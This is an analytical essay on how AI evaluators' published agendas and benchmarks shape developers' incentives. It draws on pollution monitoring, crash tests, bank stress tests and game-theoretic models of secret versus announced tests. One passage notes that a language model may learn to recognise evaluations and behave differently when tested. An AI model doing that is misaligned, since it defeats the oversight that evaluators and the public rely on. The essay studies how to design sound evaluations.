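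Another explanation is that the scientists who applied were already moving towards the topic. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with similar non-applicants to reduce this problem, but they do not claim to have ruled it out. Rejected applicants had responded to an offer of funding, so their behaviour doesn't show how scientists would respond to a list of priorities without funding. The result also conflicts with Myers's finding that winners moved closer to the topic than losers did, at least for a few years.

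There is one clear case of an evaluator's published list influencing another funder without the evaluator paying for it. At least four of the research questions in Coefficient Giving's 2025 call come from the British institute's list of priorities for academic collaborations, according to the call's footnotes. One is whether researchers can divide dangerous capabilities into parts and track each separately. The case doesn't show that the list alone would influence researchers, because Coefficient Giving offered its own money for the work.

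A proper test would publish a random half of a set of equally important topics and offer grants for a random half of the published ones. Comparing published topics without grants to unpublished ones would isolate the effect of publication. No study of AI evaluation appears to have done this.

### How shared benchmarks concentrate research

Researchers can also converge on a topic because everyone else uses the same test. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied this with data from Papers With Code, a site that catalogued machine learning papers and the datasets they used. For each of 133 kinds of task, such as face recognition, they measured how unevenly papers used the available datasets:

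G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. This is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, with a correction for small samples. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, a task with four datasets would score 0.60 if one accounted for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each.

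The median task had a concentration score of 0.60 in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of each task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

The rise was weaker for language tasks, and whether the trend was up or down depended on the statistical model. But *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the rest.

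A newer study of benchmarks for large language models, *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025), starts from a public registry of 248 benchmarks. It scores each benchmark's influence as log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars), where stars are bookmarks on the software site GitHub, and divides the score among the institutions of the benchmark's authors. It reports a Gini coefficient of 0.89, with three institutions holding almost half of all influence and the largest holding 31%. It finds no statistically significant trend over time.

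These figures are inconsistent. Cebrian and colleagues also report that the squares of all the institutions' shares, another standard measure of concentration, sum to 0.042. A 31% share would contribute 0.096 by itself, and a total of 0.042 would mean that no institution held more than about 20%. They also used a language model to identify where authors had worked. Influence is probably concentrated, but the exact shares are unreliable.

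When research concentrates on a few datasets, a whole field can share the same blind spot. Koch and colleagues note that face recognition research relied on a small number of datasets, many with significant racial and gender biases. The first facial analysis audit had found a similar problem.

Paying for new tests may not solve this. Cebrian and colleagues simulated evaluators who mostly chose popular benchmarks but occasionally created new ones. A small supply of new benchmarks was enough to stop any one from dominating, while making evaluators avoid overused tests had little effect. But Koch and colleagues found that most research communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks, yet used their own less than the borrowed ones. Researchers have good reason to stick with a well-known benchmark because a strong result on it is easier to publish. A funder that wants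 people to use a new test may therefore need an evaluator to adopt it, as the British and American institutes did with Cybench.

### Coordination and neglected risks

Shared priorities have practical benefits. Britain's AISI, Coefficient Giving and Anthropic encouraged applicants to use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Sharing the same software makes it easier for one evaluator to run another's tests. AISI also offered to introduce bounty applicants with similar ideas to each other, which could prevent duplication better than a list of topics, since a list doesn't show who is already working on what. Well-known benchmarks also let researchers compare results and spare smaller universities the cost of building their own.

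A published list of priorities may draw researchers and money away from the topics it omits. If established scientists are as reluctant to change topic as Myers estimates, few will leave an unlisted risk for a listed one, but that reluctance also makes a list less effective at attracting them. Newcomers and funders can move more easily. A graduate student can choose to study cyberattacks rather than the working conditions of data labellers without giving up any expertise, and a funder can move its budget to a new topic in its next round of grants.

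Coordination is therefore better documented than harm to unlisted topics, partly because nobody has measured the harm. Overlap between the lists makes such harm more likely. For example, the calls from Coefficient Giving and Anthropic include cyberattacks, as the government lists do. Of the 134 benchmarks in the registry that met Cebrian and colleagues' criteria for openness, 13 specifically covered fairness or bias and four covered toxic language.

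Funders can leave room for topics they haven't thought of. In 2025 Coefficient Giving said it would consider benchmarks for unlisted capabilities if applicants could show, with a specific threat model, that a catastrophe would require those capabilities. This exception would help a researcher who had noticed a new route to a pandemic, but not one who wanted to test medical answers in Welsh. Koch and colleagues recommend significant funding for people at less wealthy institutions to create datasets, which might bring in topics that the current list-makers would not choose.

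## What other inspected industries show about announcing tests

Researchers have measured what happens outside the scope of tests in other industries, but nobody has measured what happens to AI risks that evaluators leave off their lists. Researchers used a satellite to measure air quality on days when pollution monitors were off, and engineers crashed the untested side of cars that had done well on the tested side. US bank stress tests and the examination priorities of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are more like an AI evaluation agenda, but there is less evidence about how firms respond to them.

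| Case | Kind of notice | What the tested party knows in advance | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Timing | The days when monitors will run | Satellite readings on other days |
| Car safety | Test design and content | The speed, the barrier and the side of the car | Crashes on the other side |
| Bank stress tests | Test design and content | The models and a draft of the scenarios | Losses that the models underestimate |
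| SEC examinations | Topics | The year's priorities | Conduct on unlisted topics |

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

US counties that exceed federal limits on particle pollution face tighter rules for their factories and can lose highway funding. In the 2000s, most monitors collected particles on filters, which staff had to retrieve and then analyse in a laboratory. Running a site every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore let roughly 600 sites run every sixth day, and it published the calendar before each year began.

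Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that followed the one-day-in-six schedule at some point between 2001 and 2013. The monitors themselves could not supply the comparison, so Zou used a NASA satellite that estimates how many particles are in the air from how much sunlight they block. In slightly simplified form, the equation was:

log(aerosolₛₜ) = β · offₜ + timeₜ + siteₛ + weatherₛₜ + εₛₜ

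Here aerosol is the satellite reading around site s on day t, and off is 1 on unmonitored days and 0 on monitored days. The next three terms account for the season and day of the week, lasting differences between sites, and the weather, and ε is the remaining variation. β is the pollution gap between unmonitored and monitored days. Very little else in a county changes every sixth day, so a gap is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule.

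Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was much larger in counties at risk of breaking the annual limit for fine particles. It was more than 7% when a county's level in the previous month had been above the limit, and Zou found no gap when the level had been far below it.

Several checks support this explanation. There was no gap at sites that ran every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the same six-day calendar but measured other hazardous pollutants, which had no legal limit to enforce. Zou also looked at 490 sites that closed, and the gap of about 2.1% around them disappeared after they shut down.

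The closures also help explain the gap. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have run and hardly changed on other days. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on monitored days without raising them later in the week. The air was cleaner on monitored days, but the official readings understated pollution during the rest of the year.

Local governments probably helped coordinate these cuts, since individual factories rarely know how close their county is to the limit. On days when monitors were running, cities were about 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. In a separate paper, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined whether local governments also skip monitoring when they expect bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The researchers chose that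 monitor because people already suspected officials of turning it off during a 2013 traffic jam, so the figure is not typical.

Testing more often may solve much of the problem, even if the dates stay public. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. This is encouraging for evaluators who can't test by surprise, although Zou did find some response at such sites when they were far from any daily monitor.

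The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that applies a strict filter to its model during the weeks of an evaluation and relaxes it afterwards. An evaluator could look for this by repeating some tests later through an ordinary customer account. The size of the pollution gap is a poor guide to how often developers would do this, because a factory gives up production on each clean day, whereas a developer can change a filter in minutes. But a developer that trains its model to do better in an evaluation will usually release that same model, so the change lasts beyond the test.

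### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US car insurers, publishes its crash test procedures in full. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. This imitates a car clipping a tree or an oncoming vehicle, which is dangerous because the impact misses the main energy-absorbing structure at the front. By then nearly every car did well in the older test, in which 40% of the width hits the barrier. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the older test.

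By mid-2016, 13 carmakers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. The carmakers strengthened the cabin, sometimes extended the bumper, and often lengthened the side airbags, as IIHS (2017) describes.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings.

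| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Good | Poor |

The RAV4 did worst. The crash pushed its structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and its door came open. When engineers took off the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on each side. The Forester and the CX-5 also held up much worse on the passenger's side, but they looked symmetrical, so an inspection of the design would have missed the difference. Their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material only where the test applied.

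Seven vehicles are a small sample, and not every difference came from tuning to the test. The driver's side is naturally stronger because the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace it. IIHS considered the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V to be within the normal variation between crashes. It had also encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many trips have no passenger. There is no sign of displacement either, because nobody had crashed the passenger's side of these models before the redesigns, and it may have been just as weak then.

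Two of the vehicles, including the RAV4, did well when IIHS also ran the older, 40% test on the passenger's side. According to IIHS, this is because countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side of the car, so a company that sells the same model worldwide has to protect both sides. By contrast, only IIHS ran the small overlap test. If the same holds for AI, several evaluators that cover one topic with different tests would lead developers to improve more broadly than one evaluator with a single well-known test would, even if all the tests were public.

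Even the narrow improvement on the driver's side saved lives on real roads. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could be due to chance. Some of the benefit may come from other safety improvements, since companies that redesign a car for one test often change more than one thing.

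In 2017, IIHS added a passenger-side test to its driver-side one. A rough equivalent for an AI evaluator would be to announce a test of harmful requests in English and later repeat the requests in Welsh. The analogy is weaker for the driver's side, where a stronger door pillar protects people in real crashes because the forces are much the same as in the test. By contrast, an evaluator may learn little from a model's refusal of one wording about how it will respond to another.

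### Publishing the models behind bank stress tests

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress required the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, to run stress tests on the largest banks. The Fed imagines a severe recession and uses 21 models to project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. Since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and the rules measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets after weighting them by risk. The extra requirement from the stress test is:

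buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends

A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the imagined recession and plans dividends worth 0.5% of its weighted assets would therefore need a buffer of 3.5%.

The Federal Reserve already sent banks its stress test scenarios each February and described its models in outline. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to also publish the models' equations and coefficients every year, and to invite public comment on the scenarios and on any important change to the models before using them.

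The main objection to publishing the models is that banks will buy assets whose losses the models underestimate. Suppose the published equations predict losses of 5% on a type of office loan that would lose 15% in a recession. A bank could buy these loans knowing that it would have to hold less capital against them than it should. If many banks exploited the same error, they would all be exposed to the same fall in office prices, and the stress test would show them all to be safe. This would be displacement, because risk would move to where the test is least accurate.

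Barr (2025), a member of the Fed's board, made this argument in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He also expected banks to make their balance sheets look safer around the test date and to object only to the parts of the models that raise their requirements, which would gradually make the test easier. He pointed out that the Fed was publishing the models while asking the public whether it should, and could not take them back if the public said no.

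The Federal Reserve accepted much of this. In its proposal, it acknowledged that disclosure could help banks minimise their capital requirements, let risks build up where the models are weak, and lead banks to neglect their own risk models. It concluded that the benefits of disclosure outweighed these risks but, as Barr noted, did not estimate how much gaming would lower capital. The board therefore disagreed more about how much banks' responses would matter than about whether banks would respond.

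The case for disclosure rests on fairness as well as better models. A test that determines a bank's capital requirement can cost it a lot of money, and a bank cannot effectively challenge an equation it has never seen. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (quoted in Volkova, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). The last complaint seems a little strong, since the Fed's proposal cites a successful appeal by Goldman Sachs in 2024. Disclosure would also let academics look for errors that hurt the public and that banks have no reason to report.

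Two parts of the proposal are meant to limit gaming while keeping the models public. The first would move the date of the balance sheets that the Fed tests from 31 December to 30 September, before it publishes the draft scenarios, so that banks could no longer adjust the tested positions after reading the scenarios. The drawback is that the balance sheets would be three months older. The second would change the test in which the Fed applies a sudden market shock to banks with large trading businesses. The Fed could pick any date in a full year for the positions it tests, instead of a date within a five-month window, which would make temporary adjustments more expensive to maintain.

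In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios much like its drafts and left existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so it could consider comments on the models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*. He saw the freeze as an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because banks' requirements would not reflect their current risks.

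The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September by a vote of 6–1, with Barr opposed (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will take comments on the scenarios and on important model changes every year, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with little effect on their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). Trading banks will also face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. Banking groups had sued the Fed in December 2024 over the secrecy of the tests, and dropped the case on 3 December 2026 (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

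It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models. All the large banks passed the 2026 test and then paid record sums to shareholders, but they had little reason to game it because the Fed had already decided that the results would not change their capital buffers.

The Fed will at least be able to see whether banks are moving into assets that its models favour, because large banks send it up to 17 filings a year with details of individual loans and trading positions. An AI evaluator seldom sees a developer's training data or how the developer divides its staff between risks. The fairness argument also applies only partly to AI. It would be strong if a score could block an AI model's release, but a developer in a voluntary test with no set consequences has less of a claim to see the scoring rules in advance.

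### The SEC's examination priorities

The SEC supervises investment advisers, brokers and other financial firms, and each year its examiners publish a list of priorities, such as cybersecurity or advisers' conflicts of interest. The list names topics but not the firms that examiners will visit. Examiners aren't committed to particular questions and can look at other subjects too. The list is therefore closer in form to the AI Security Institute's agenda than the other cases are.

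The SEC says it publishes the list to tell firms and investors which risks concern it most. The agency examines only a minority of advisers in any year, but publishing the list could also lead firms it never visits to check their own conduct. The economist Edward Lazear's theory of announced enforcement helps to analyse this possibility.

There is no established estimate of how much firms change their conduct in response to the SEC's published priorities. Law firms send clients advice about the priorities every year, so regulated firms clearly pay attention, but a firm could respond by rewriting its compliance manual and treating its customers exactly as before. Counting the violations that examiners find wouldn't settle the question, because examiners look harder at listed topics and might find more violations there even if firms had improved. A better study would use a record that examiners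 don't control, such as customer complaints, to compare topics newly added to the list with similar topics that weren't added. The SEC's practice shows that a regulator can publish its topics every year and still keep its questions private, but without such a study it is unclear whether firms respond with real improvement, narrow improvement or displacement.

The comparison with AI also fails because the SEC supervises thousands of firms, so each one can't be sure whether examiners will come. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and each can expect evaluators to test its next release. An AI evaluator that wants to keep developers uncertain would have to do so through its choice of tasks or topics. The SEC can also demand a firm's records by law, whereas many AI evaluations depend on the developer's cooperation.

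### Retraining and recorded prompts

Carmakers usually need years to redesign a vehicle's structure, so IIHS could use the same driver-side test for years and still learn from it. An AI developer can retrain a model in weeks, often in less time than an evaluator needs to build a second test. A narrow fix could therefore spread through the industry before anyone could expose it. But fast retraining also lets a developer give a genuine safety improvement to all its users at once, while older cars with weak passenger sides stay on the road.

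IIHS can also crash a car in its own laboratory without the maker's help, but AI evaluators often have to use the developer's servers, so a developer could save the prompts from an unannounced test and train on them before the next round. The satellite in Zou's study could repeat the same check for 13 years because polluters could not benefit from knowing about it unless they also cut pollution on all the other days.

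Unlike a car's steel, its software may behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Engineers had to write that behaviour deliberately, whereas a language model may learn to recognise evaluations from its training data without anyone intending it.

The pollution and crash studies also had good measures of the harm that regulators wanted to prevent. Zou could measure particles in the air, and IIHS could compare its ratings with deaths on the road. A similar check might be possible for AI-assisted fraud, where police and banks record losses. There are too few cases of AI helping with biological weapons to measure harm this way, so evaluators would have to judge a developer's response almost entirely from further tests.

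## A model of how much an evaluator should reveal

Economists and computer scientists have modelled in several ways how announcing a test changes a developer's incentives. The models rest on strong assumptions, so they can't predict what a particular company will do. They are useful mainly for identifying which facts matter, such as how much a developer would lose by failing.

### Secret and announced patrols

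Suppose the police have 10 patrols for 100 equally busy roads, and speeders who meet a patrol pay a fine of 100. If the police keep the locations secret, a speeder on any road has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a patrol, so the expected fine is 10. If they announce the locations, speeders always pay on the 10 patrolled roads and never on the other 90.

| What speeding is worth to each driver | Secret patrols | Announced patrols |
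|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody speeds anywhere | Nobody speeds on 10 roads, everyone speeds on 90 |
| 20 | Everyone speeds everywhere | Nobody speeds on 10 roads, everyone speeds on 90 |

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) applies this reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard are like the drivers who gain 20 from speeding. A small chance that a question will come up won't make them study the whole syllabus, so Lazear concludes that they should be told exactly what the test requires. Students who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if they don't know the questions, but announcing the questions would let them skip most of it.

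Suppose an AI evaluator has time to test two of ten possible topics, and failing a topic delays the release and costs the developer $10 million. If the evaluator keeps its choice secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of being tested and so an expected cost of $2 million. The developer then fixes every topic that it can fix for less than that. If the evaluator announces its choice, the developer fixes those two topics, spending up to $10 million on each, and ignores the other eight. Secrecy therefore gets more topics fixed if more than two of the ten can be fixed for less than $2 million each.

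The evaluator can also announce one topic and keep the other secret. Suppose eight topics cost $1 million each to fix and two cost $5 million each. The developer fixes the eight cheap topics if both choices are secret, and only the two chosen topics if both are announced. But if the evaluator announces one expensive topic and secretly picks the other from the eight cheap ones, leaving a cheap topic unfixed has an expected cost of $1.25 million, which is more than the $1 million fix. The developer then fixes nine of the ten topics. This requires the evaluator to know roughly what each topic would cost the developer to fix, which outsiders seldom do.

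The size of the penalty also matters. If failing cost only $4 million, each secret topic would carry an expected cost of $0.8 million and the developer would fix none of them, whereas an announcement would still lead it to fix two cheap ones. This favours announcing topics in voluntary tests, where failure often has little consequence. Secret patrols also deter drivers only if they know about the patrols and the fine. An evaluator that keeps its chosen topics secret on this model would still publish the full list of candidates and the consequences of failing.

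The SEC announces its examination priorities, but firms don't know whether they will be examined. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a visit, and examiners cover two topics out of ten. If they keep the topics secret, the firm has a 2% chance of being examined on any one topic. If they announce them, the chance is 10% for the two listed topics and zero for the rest. Firms are then willing to spend five times as much on the listed topics as they would if the topics were secret.

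### Hiding how much each measure counts

Lazear's police have too few patrols to cover every road, but Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) argue in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* that secrecy can also help an evaluator that measures everything. In their model, an employer measures a worker's performance on two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. If the employer publishes how much each measure counts, the worker can concentrate on whichever task pays more for the effort. Similarly, some American law schools cut their full-time places to raise their students' median test score, which counts towards a ranking whose weights U.S. News publishes.

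Ederer and colleagues consider pay formulas that add up the two results with fixed weights. They prove that if the employer publishes the weights, even offering a choice of formulas can't get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. Their solution is for the employer to commit to two formulas, one favouring each task, and toss a coin to choose between them after the worker has done the work. A worker who dislikes risk will then put effort into both tasks as insurance.

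In the simplest version, only the task that the coin picks counts. The difference in effort between the easier and the harder task is then:

gap = ln λ / (rβ)

Here λ is how hard the harder task is relative to the easier one, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and β is the pay for each unit of measured performance. Suppose the harder task is 20% harder (λ = 1.2) and β is 1. A worker with r = 1 puts 0.31 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. A worker with r = 4 puts in 0.23 and 0.19. A worker who doesn't mind risk does only the easier task, because choosing between the formulas by coin toss gives the same average pay as publishing a formula with equal weights.

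The drawback is that the worker bears more risk and will want higher pay in return. Ederer and colleagues show that a published formula is better unless three conditions hold:

- the employer doesn't know which task the worker prefers
- the worker dislikes risk enough to work on both tasks
- the employer values balanced effort more than the worker values specialising

Even then, hiding the weights isn't always best. It works better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the measures contain little random error. The same reasoning applies when there are many tasks and the employer rewards a random few. Rewarding fewer tasks encourages more balanced effort but exposes the worker to more risk.

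Two of the conditions seem plausible for AI. A developer usually knows better than an evaluator which risks are easy to reduce. Balance also matters for safety, since strong protection against cyberattacks doesn't make up for weak protection against biological weapons. It is less clear that developers dislike risk enough. A startup that depends on one release might prepare for every topic, while a large company could accept an occasional bad result. An evaluator also usually can't pay developers for bearing the risk, so some might refuse to take part in a voluntary programme.

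The idea is much older than the mathematics. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates shouldn't know which part of a subject an exam would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it. In 2004 Bevan and Hood made a similar argument about English hospitals, which had gamed a published list of performance indicators.

### When the evaluator doesn't know every task

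The police know all the roads and the employer knows both tasks, but an AI evaluator may never have thought of some of the abilities or risks that matter. The developer might have found them through private tests or customer complaints. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong and colleagues, includes this possibility in its model.

They start with F, the set of all tasks that matter. A task can be a single prompt or a whole benchmark, so it can also represent a topic. A model θ achieves a performance of f(θ) on task f, and society gives that task a weight of μ(f), with the weights adding up to 1. The evaluator wants to maximise the weighted average:

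u(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ)

The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks in F, and there may be tasks that neither knows. They act in this order:

1. The evaluator publishes its scoring rule and its method for choosing tasks, which may involve chance.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the model's score.

The developer cares only about its expected score. If the evaluator uses a fixed, public set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else.

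Truong and colleagues prove that such a set can't guarantee the best outcome when the evaluator doesn't know every task. They take any model that doesn't get the top published score and invent an extra task at which it is so good that it becomes the best choice for society. The developer still builds the model with the top score. The theorem therefore shows that a bad case can exist, but not that it is common or serious. If an unlisted task needs the same skills as the listed ones, the developer will do well on it without trying, just as Tülu 3's maths training helped on an unseen maths test. The same argument would also show that a random test can't guarantee the best outcome if the developer hadn't thought of the invented task either.

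### A random draw from a hidden list

In the simplest form of randomised evaluation that Truong and colleagues study, the evaluator picks one task from a list that the developer can't see. The developer has to guess what is on the list, so it builds the model with the highest expected score according to its beliefs.

For example, suppose there are two equally important skills. A model has nonnegative abilities a in the first and b in the second, with a² + b² = 1, so improving one skill means giving up some of the other. The model's average performance is (a + b)/2. If the evaluator announces that it will test only the first skill, the developer builds a model with a = 1 and b = 0, which averages 0.50. The best possible model has equal abilities and averages 0.71.

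Suppose the evaluator still has a test for only the first skill, but the developer doesn't know this and believes the test has an 80% chance of covering the first skill and a 20% chance of covering the second. The developer then maximises 0.8a + 0.2b, which gives roughly the model (0.97, 0.24) and an average of 0.61.

| Believed chance of each skill | Model (a, b) | Average performance | Loss compared with the best model | Proved limit on the loss |
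|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| 80% and 20% | (0.97, 0.24) | 0.61 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 60% and 40% | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 50% and 50% | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from the main result about random tests:

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃)

Here π̃ is the developer's belief about which task will come up, and B is the largest difference in performance between any two models on any task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the developer's beliefs and society's weights. For the 80% belief, it is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

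The result guarantees that there is no loss if the developer's beliefs match society's priorities, but otherwise it may guarantee very little. In this example B is 1, so the loss can't exceed 1 anyway, and a limit of 1.2 adds no information. A slightly different proof would halve the limit to 2B · TV, but that is 0.6 here, which is still six times the actual loss.

The improvement also comes from hiding the list, not from drawing tasks at random. A developer that knew the list would prepare for a random draw exactly as it would for a test of the whole list, because the expected score is the same and the developer doesn't mind risk. The worker in Ederer and colleagues' model does mind risk, and so prepares for both known tasks as insurance. An evaluator could therefore get the same one-time benefit by testing every task on a secret list. The reason to draw only a few tasks is to reveal less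 before the next test.

### What repeated tests reveal

A score from one task is very noisy. If performance varies across tasks with a standard deviation of σ, the average of k tasks has a variance of about σ²/k. With σ = 0.5, as when a model passes half the tasks, a one-task score has a standard error of 50 percentage points. Averaging 25 tasks reduces this to 10 points.

But using more tasks also tells the developer more about what the evaluator tests. In the repeated version of the game, the developer sees the tasks after each round and updates its beliefs. After it has seen m tasks, its belief is an average of what the evaluator has tested so far, with weight m/(m + |F|), and its original belief, with the remaining weight. |F| is the number of tasks that matter. Truong and colleagues prove that if the original belief matched society's priorities, then:

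loss ≤ 4Bm / (m + |F|)

If the evaluator tests four of the 400 tasks each round, the developer has seen 40 after ten rounds. The developer then gives past tests a weight of 9%, and the limit on the loss is about 0.36. With B = 1, the limit reaches 1 when m is a third of |F|, or about 133 tasks, and is uninformative from then on.

The limit also assumes that developers change their minds slowly, because the proof gives their original belief as much weight as |F| observations. If that belief had the weight of only 10 observations, the limit would exceed 1 after four tasks.

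The evaluator can counter this by learning about its blind spots. Users may report failures that no test predicted, for example, or an audit may show that the tests cover too few languages. In the model, the evaluator finds a gap each round, with larger gaps more likely to come to light, and updates its mix of tests:

new mix = (1 − ρ) × old mix + ρ × tasks close to the gap

The correction rate ρ is the share of the mix that the evaluator replaces each round. At ρ = 0.1, about 35% of the original mix remains after ten rounds. What the developer learned from old tests goes out of date, so its useful knowledge levels off at about k/ρ tasks, where k is the number of tasks the evaluator uses each round. With k = 4 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 40 tasks. The evaluator's bias also shrinks, though some may remain because the corrections are imprecise.

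Truong and colleagues combine the two costs of the evaluator's choice of k, noise and long-run leakage, into a single loss:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k)

The loss is smallest at:

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

With |F| = 400, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, k* is 20 divided by 5.82, or about 3.4 tasks per round. Faster correction allows a larger test, so doubling ρ raises k* to 4.7. The formula applies only if ρ|F| exceeds σ². An evaluator that never corrects its mix should use as many tasks as it can, because the developer will eventually learn what it tests anyway.

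The formula is a poor guide to how many tasks a real evaluator should use. A score from three tasks would have a standard error of 29 points, which is far too noisy to decide whether a company can release a model. The formula gives such a low number because L(k) gives one unit of variance the same weight as one unit of lost performance, and an evaluator may care much more about accuracy. The leakage term also omits the factor 4B from the earlier limit. Including it, with B = 1, would cut k* from 3.4 to about 1.6.

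### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues also simulated the game using data from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They analysed how 48 AI systems had answered 13,542 questions and estimated that eight underlying skills explained the pattern of results. They then built a set of 400 tasks, each needing some mix of these skills. The evaluator could see only four of the skills, which limited it to 90 tasks. The developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight skills.

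When the evaluator announced its tasks, the model's performance across all 400 tasks stayed well below the best possible level. Announcing more tasks didn't solve this, because they all tested the same four skills. When the evaluator drew a task in secret, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had practised on enough tasks came close to the best possible result. Developers that knew about fewer skills did worse.

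The simulation provides limited support for the theory, because the real data determined only which skills each task needed. The researchers assumed that the evaluator would miss half the skills and that a model could improve at one skill only at the expense of another. In practice, more computing power or better data can improve several skills at once. The simulation shows how large the effect is under these assumptions, but it includes no data on how real companies respond.

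Truong and colleagues then ran the repeated game for 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss from leakage grew over time, and faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. But the losses were small throughout. The chart of them tops out at 0.006, while average performance in the one-round simulation was roughly 0.25 to 0.55.

Another chart, covering up to 64 tasks per round, shows total losses of around 8 over the 200 rounds in the worst cases, or 0.04 per round. This is hard to reconcile with the first chart, which went up to 32 tasks. Even the higher figure is far below the proved limits. The worst results came from using many tasks per round and rarely correcting the mix, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

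They also compared the formula for k* with the best value they found by simulation:

| Correction rate ρ | k* from the formula | Best k in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.66 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11.52 | 34 |

The formula was too high by a factor of three in one case and too low by the same factor in the other. The second error matters less, because a wide range of values worked almost equally well in that case. The check used a σ of √2, nearly three times the largest value possible for scores between 0 and 1, so the comparison may not hold at more realistic levels of noise.

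### What the developer has to believe

Hiding the list helps only if the developer knows about tasks that the evaluator has missed and thinks they might be on the test. Truong and colleagues argue that leading developers are well informed, citing OpenAI's investment in new benchmarks as an example. But a developer can know about a risk and still be confident that nobody will test for it.

A published agenda affects this confidence. When the AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse without giving its exact tests, a developer has reason to prepare for many kinds of cyberattack. But the institute has announced that it won't focus on bias, so keeping its test questions secret gives developers little reason to work on bias. The institute has also said that some of its objectives are unpublished, which may give developers more reason to work on unlisted topics if they believe those objectives could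 cover them.

Secrecy can also make things worse if the developer guesses badly. Suppose the first of the two skills now accounts for 90% of what matters to society. If the evaluator announces that it will test only that skill, the developer builds the model (1, 0), which has a weighted performance of 0.90, just below the best possible 0.91. If the evaluator hides its plans and the developer thinks both skills are equally likely to be tested, it builds (0.71, 0.71) and performance falls to 0.71. An evaluator that is confident it knows the most important risks may therefore do better to announce them.

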